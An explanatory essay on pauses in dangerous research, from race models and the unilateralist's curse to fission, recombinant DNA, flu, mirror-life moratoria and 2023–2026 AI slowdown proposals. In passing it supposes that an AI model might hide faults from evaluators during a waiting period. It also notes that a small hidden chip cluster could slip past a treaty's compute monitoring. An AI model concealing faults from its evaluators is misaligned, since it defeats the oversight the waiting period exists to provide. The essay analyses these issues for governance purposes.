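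A leader can only estimate how far ahead it is. Suppose a pause would reduce its risk of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but a careless rival that overtook it would have a 40% risk. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below 20%. A cautious leader would therefore end the pause well before using up its estimated lead. Drexler likewise wanted a lead "comfortable enough" that nobody would panic.

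Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists. If he is right, a leading developer that pauses years earlier may use up its lead and have to rush through the stage when extra time would have helped most.

### Why the most optimistic developer tends to decide

Restraint can fail even if nobody is trying to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone and will do so if they judge that it would do more good than harm.

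People make errors when they judge the value of an action. If any member of a group can take the action alone, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough for it to happen, even if most of the others recognise that it is harmful. The most optimistic member therefore tends to decide for everyone. The larger the group, the further that person's estimate is likely to be above the truth.

Suppose each person's estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

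1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a person deciding alone has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the same way, one party can reveal a secret that all the others keep. Probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret, until the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together in the late 1970s and published it. The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1939–40 had the same difficulty.

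The calculation assumes that people err independently. Twenty laboratories that rely on the same study will tend to be right or wrong together, so they behave more like one decision-maker than twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone. They can discuss the evidence, defer to a law or a majority vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, and people's errors are as large as the typical differences in value between actions. Someone in a group of two should then act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

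National laws can solve the unilateralist's curse within a country, but may recreate it between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. When everyone has to agree, the curse works in reverse, and a single pessimist can block a good plan. A worldwide ban is exposed to both problems, because one government that underestimates the danger can refuse to join, and one developer who underestimates it can break the ban.

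Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he was wrong to do so. The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such people may have done more good than harm in the past, when most scholars deferred too much to authority, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Even a good historical average would be a poor guide for a technology that could kill everyone, because one failure could outweigh all the successes.

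### How competition wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams of developers who want to win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

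A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams do not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n. The two are equal when

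s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. Safety is higher when capability matters more, because cutting corners then helps less.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore be careful, as Drexler hoped, only if it is far in front.

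The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

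Extra competitors usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. For example, if µ is 6 and e is 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

In the model, development is always safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. This is compatible with the advice to share evidence to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Evidence about how dangerous a technology is can make an overoptimistic developer more careful, whereas news that a rival is close behind can make a leader less careful.

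We can use the same formulas to roughly test Merkle's objection. With five teams, full enmity and everyone's capability known, the risk is 67%. If the most capable team drops out, the average risk is still 67%, because the new leader is, on average, just as far ahead of its nearest rival. If the second most capable team drops out instead, the leader's average advantage doubles and the risk falls to about 38%, so restraint by a follower can make the leader safer. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally willing to cut corners, while Merkle worries that the careful ones would leave first.

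In this model the teams choose their precautions once, and none can stop and see whether the others do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that can stop and watch their rivals. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe one another well, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. According to the review of such models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain. So although more information can make a race more dangerous, it can also make a pause easier to keep. An inspector could provide the information that helps sustain a pause by confirming that a rival had stopped, without revealing how far it had got.

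*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It models the choice as one between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a country whose rivals have all paused should also pause if it considers a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. A government that puts the risk at 1% would have to consider a catastrophe more than 99 times as bad, so such a moratorium depends heavily on governments agreeing about the danger.

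### Experiments with people

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment similar in structure to the unilateralist's curse. Participants could each cool a shared climate but preferred different temperatures. Whoever wanted the most cooling could impose it on everyone, and total cooling exceeded what was best for the group. Giving participants a way to counteract one another's cooling led to heavy losses and very unequal payoffs. Unlike people in the unilateralist's curse, who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, the participants had different goals.

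Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies in a race. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

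Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This suggests that players may partly copy each other's restraint as well as their recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that it does not prove one player's choice caused the other's.

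The evidence that a lead makes people careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant without players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe again.

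Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who had them, whereas a real disaster could harm everyone. Players could neither stop nor use a lead to make their next step safer, so the experiment did not test the kind of pause Drexler recommended.

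## Pauses that scientists imposed on their own research

Unlike the players in that experiment, real scientists can stop, and several times they have stopped or tried to stop work whose results they feared. Most of these pauses were short, so it is easier to see how people used the time than it is with a ban lasting decades.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In 1935, years before there was much to hide, Leo Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, which it was by the methods he then had in mind.

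News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, and physicists needed to know whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were trying to measure this: Enrico Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons were found. But he had told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without one, so the French assumed he had given up, and in March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

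Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a better scheme, in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, and editors would delay printing them. Prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

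Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, records that Joliot refused to join the pact to withhold publication. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power research. A misleading press release had also convinced them that an American group had already announced their result. Columbia then released its papers, about three weeks after Fermi had agreed to wait.

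This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the group least worried about a bomb decided for everyone. In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons, which prompted German physicists to write to their government and helped start official research in Britain. A longer silence might have delayed both, though perhaps only by months. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes it as "common knowledge" in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer.

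Szilard kept trying, withholding a paper of his own in February 1940 and suggesting extra pay for young physicists to make up for the reputation they would lose by not publishing. The government's uranium committee left censorship to the scientists. In June, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would release harmless papers and circulate the others privately, and he expected to publish those eventually with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Government secrecy later took over, and the public learned little until Smyth's report in August 1945.

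Breit needed agreement from far fewer people than Szilard had. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and no foreign laboratory could veto the plan. Breit also wrote as a committee chairman, while Szilard had been a refugee without a job. By then the war had made secrecy seem reasonable even to physicists who had opposed it six months earlier.

Historians disagree about how much this secrecy hurt the German programme. Pegram, the physicist in charge at Columbia, had persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, abandoned graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, gives the mistake much less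 weight. Army scientists in Germany learned that impurities could explain the bad result, but they judged heavy water more economical, and in 1942 the authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. If Walker is right, the Germans would probably have failed even with Fermi's figure.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

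Szilard wanted to keep Hitler from getting an atomic bomb, and the Americans used the delay to build their own. Nobody had planned to use the delay to work out how to control such weapons internationally.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some worried about what an escaped bacterium might do. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. That July, eleven scientists published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or drug resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses, until an international conference had considered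 the risks. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique, both signed, so some of the scientists who were furthest ahead were offering to give up part of their lead.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. Scientists had little temptation to cheat, because few groups had mastered the technique, most other research could continue, and the conference was only seven months away. Anyone who cheated would also have had trouble publishing the results. Funders encouraged compliance too, since Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to stop and most American biologists depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health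 (NIH).

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. The lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. The scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out these rules. The precautions included sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

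In June 1976 NIH turned this plan into detailed guidelines for everyone it funded. It could not impose them on private companies, but most said they would comply. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied the question. It then let the work resume under slightly stricter conditions.

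Safety tests and meetings of infectious disease specialists suggested that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, so NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt. This is close to the adaptive rule that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, in which a regulator starts cautiously and raises the limit as she learns.

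Without the moratorium, researchers would probably have done the postponed experiments in late 1974 and, judging by what they learned later, caused no disaster. The direct safety benefit was therefore small, though nobody could have known this at the time. The seven-month pause also did little harm to research, but the guidelines that followed did more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to work at a military laboratory in England because it had no suitable laboratory at home. Genentech, a new company, made it first using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

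The rules may also have prevented stricter legislation, since Congress considered several bills on the research in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Biologists kept most of the control over their field, and their critics saw this as the problem with Asilomar. The organisers had limited the discussion to "potential biohazards", as the summary statement put it. They left out the genetic alteration of people and the use of the technique in weapons, and hardly anyone at the meeting represented the wider public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

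A narrow agenda helped the 150 people at Asilomar reach agreement in four days. The meeting might have produced nothing if it had tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings. But the agenda also left out biological weapons. Soviet biologists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering in banned weapons. The meeting's safety rules could not have prevented this, because they were written for laboratories acting in good faith.

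Russo looked back after 25 years in *Reconsidering Asilomar* and found that regulating biotechnology had become no easier. By then the field had many more researchers, and far more of them worked for companies.

### Influenza research since 2012

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. That December an American advisory board asked two journals to leave important details out of the teams' papers.

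On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause, which lasted just over a year. In February, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured publishing the papers in full. The American board then changed its mind, voting 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. The US government also issued its first general policy for reviewing biological research that could be misused.

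When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said it had been meant to provide time to explain the benefits of their work, describe the precautions they already took, and let governments review their policies. The first two aims assumed that the work would resume. Laboratories with American funding waited until February, when the US government announced new funding rules. In August some of the same researchers said they planned similar work on H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun infecting people in China.

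Accidents in 2014 reopened the argument. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, staff there shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved the disputed experiments, but they made it harder to trust that the best laboratories were safe. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten.

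This pause had a specific purpose, to assess the risks and benefits and write a policy. A consulting firm produced an assessment of more than a thousand pages, the National Academies held two public meetings, and the advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system was ready for a government panel to review the riskiest proposals. The panel approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but the public learned of the approvals only in February 2019, from a journalist.

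The assessment did not settle how dangerous the research was. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that, with its precautions, his laboratory should cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in tens of billions of years. If each of the 11 projects that stayed on hold was as risky as Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, pausing them for three years avoided a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic, which would justify a large sacrifice. On Fouchier's figures, the pause avoided almost no risk and delayed research that might have helped people prepare for natural outbreaks.

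The unresolved question of whether the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory made the research a partisan issue. The government issued stricter rules in 2024. On 5 May 2025, a day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

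The order allowed 120 days to write a new policy, a deadline that passed in September 2025. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that officials used to work from a limited list of pathogens but must now consider what an experiment could lead to.

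Federal agencies may no longer fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent panel must first review any project that might meet it, and should answer within 90 days. Researchers still make the first judgement about their own proposals, but the panel may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The suspension of May 2025 continues until agencies have set up the reviews and issued detailed guidance, which is due by January 2027.

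The prohibition covers only federally funded research, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Reason (2025) notes that under earlier rules, agencies such as NIH decided which of the experiments they funded needed stricter review, and that moving oversight outside the department that pays for the research would also require an act of Congress. The new panel only partly separates oversight from funding, because the funding agencies will establish it. Other critics think there are already enough committees. One told Infection Control Today (2026) that officials should first show what gap another committee would fill.

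### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called on others never to start work on creating a mirror bacterium, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but all known life uses only one form to build its DNA and only one to build its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses which normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

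They estimate that scientists won't be able to create mirror life for at least a decade. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This amounts to a moratorium that may never end. They also want limits on a few components that would bring scientists close to making a mirror cell, but no new restrictions on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. They think antibiotics and other defences could protect only some of the people and other living things at risk. A delay therefore cannot give engineers time to build a shield against mirror bacteria, which is what Drexler hoped it would do for nanotechnology.

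Funders have the most power to stop work on mirror cells, and several used to pay for it. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Several American funders have since ruled out paying for such work. Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

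Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves. Common Dreams reported that Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, had been trying to make a mirror cell until she studied the risks. No group is now known to be trying to make one, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

Participants at a February 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held discussions, and the National University of Singapore planned another for autumn 2026. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly called for national and international safeguards, and the British government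 promised to work on the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

None of this binds the world's laboratories. Some of the scientists behind the warning about mirror life wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint by scientists is not enough. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to start work on laws and treaties now because they take so long to put in place. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) expects voluntary commitments to come first and prepare the way for stronger measures.

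Other scientists think the alarm is excessive. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than natural drug-resistant germs. But Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sides are extrapolating from separate molecules to a whole bacterium, which may behave differently.

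Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, objects to a broad moratorium on early research mainly because he considers it premature. Mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", he says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Adamala and colleagues do not want a broad moratorium either. The practical disagreement is over how close scientists should get to making a living mirror cell before they stop.

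Much of that argument concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists think nobody should make one. Others want it for manufacturing drugs. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should not be set just short of disaster, because then crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow limits instead of a sweeping framework. The two positions are compatible if the narrow limits apply early enough in the research.

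Without the warning about mirror life, funders would probably have continued to support a few ambitious projects, and mirror life would still be many years off. So far the warning has redirected grants and kept some scientists from building careers and companies that depend on finishing the work. They would otherwise have become the strongest opponents of any later ban.

### What a pause needs in order to use its time

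| Pause | Who took part | Who could enforce it | Task for the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratories in several countries | Nobody | None agreed | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists | Journal editors | Screening papers | Secrecy until 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The few groups with the technique | Funders, journals | A conference on safety | Graded rules, later relaxed |
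| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 researchers | Funders, in part | Explaining the work; policy reviews | New US policies |
| Flu and coronaviruses, 2014–17 | 21 US-funded projects | NIH | Assessing risks, writing a policy | A review panel, since replaced |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | No known active projects | Funders | Testing the risk, choosing limits | Funding refusals, no treaty |

Pauses led to rules when few people had to take part, someone who controlled money or publication could enforce the pause, and everyone knew what it was for. Breit's and Berg's pauses met all three conditions, while Szilard's first attempt met only the first.

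The flu pauses test this pattern because they came close to meeting the same three conditions: few laboratories did the work, NIH paid for much of it, and the second pause had an explicit task. Rules did follow, but the government has repeatedly replaced its approach since 2012, and the same experiments have twice been allowed and then halted. The three conditions seem to be enough to get rules written but not to end a dispute.

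Sceptics of recombinant DNA research could accept weaker rules without abandoning their principles, partly because researchers could test its risks and found that their bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. The flu dispute is about how often a very rare accident will happen and how much the experiments help prevent pandemics. Years without an accident would hardly distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, and a longer pause would not have helped.

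The biologists of 1974 also had a reason to finish quickly, because they wanted to return to their experiments and could do so only by agreeing on precautions. In 2025 the officials writing the new flu policy lost nothing when they missed their deadline, and the researchers who were waiting had no power to hurry them. A pause is probably most productive when it also holds up the work of the people who must write the rules. But they may also settle for rules that are too weak, as Kennedy suspected at Asilomar.

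Researchers have far more time with mirror biology than they had in any of the earlier cases, and they can test some of the points in dispute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants to find out how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, without making anything close to a mirror bacterium. Its first simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Others are working on detection, which *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports may now be possible. If the immune system responds well, the case for a moratorium will weaken, and if it does not, governments will have better grounds for a law.

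However, nobody is in a hurry to finish the rules for mirror cells, because no scientists are waiting to resume that work. They give up little by holding back now, but they will give up more as useful research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells makes the last steps toward a mirror cell feasible. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults feel it is too early to act. She wants them to decide which developments would show that it is time to act, and who should watch for them.

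## Attempts to buy time in AI development

Biologists can argue about mirror cells years before anyone can make one, but companies already sell advanced AI, and each is trying to finish a better version before its rivals do. People who want to slow this race have proposed delays of two weeks to several decades.

### The 2023 letter and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to stop.

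No laboratory paused. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have changed its plans little. Musk announced a rival company, xAI, in July. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. The letter may have helped prompt these steps, but governments were also reacting to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT.

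The signers had chosen a task to be done during the pause, as Paul Berg's group did in 1974. Unlike Berg's group, they had no funders or journal editors who could enforce the pause, and the developers expected to earn a great deal by continuing.

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This prohibition would be a moratorium with no set end date, because it would lift once both conditions were met. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement within weeks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

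### Current proposals and the time each would buy

The most detailed plan for such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades.

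The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would ban training new models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

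Inspectors would check the limit by watching the chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rules fairly easily but would struggle to exceed the upper limit.

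Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They accept that governments lack the political will for a global treaty, and that it would give up useful AI and the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

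On 28 July 2026, AI company employees made a more modest request in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

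One of the signers was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and on 30 November he outlined a law for the leading developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can make the technology safe.

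Amodei's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then repeat the process faster. The evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The law he proposes would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

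Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the other parts of the law. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. If a model's safety had not kept up with its abilities, the developer could not train or deploy it. This rule resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

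Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, although safety researchers may use the model immediately. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It describes these steps as experiments, so it could drop them.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Position in December 2026 |
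|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Nobody paused |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and related research | Potentially decades | No government has adopted it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nothing yet | No length given | A request to the US government |
| Amodei's law, 2026 | Using a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days per model | An outline |
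| Anthropic's waiting period | The same | 14 days per model | Adopted as an experiment |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training its next model | At least six weeks | Under way |

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls for a full stop and considers the 14-day wait almost too weak to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point he fears, which he calls optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each of the six would add up to 12 weeks.

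The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If each new model doubles the pace of research, a team that waits 14 days loses only seven days of progress. Over six generations, it would lose six weeks, or six to nine months if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days.

A wait can be useful even if it delays progress only slightly, because it gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor. This is close to the stage at which Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. But two weeks is a short time to find a fault that a model might be hiding.

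### Support, opposition and the antitrust suit

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use, disagreed, and people in Washington called the idea a hoax, according to Parekh. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord it issued recommends placing outside evaluators in companies.

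Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposed law has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to the headline of Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, Parekh notes, so the politics may change.
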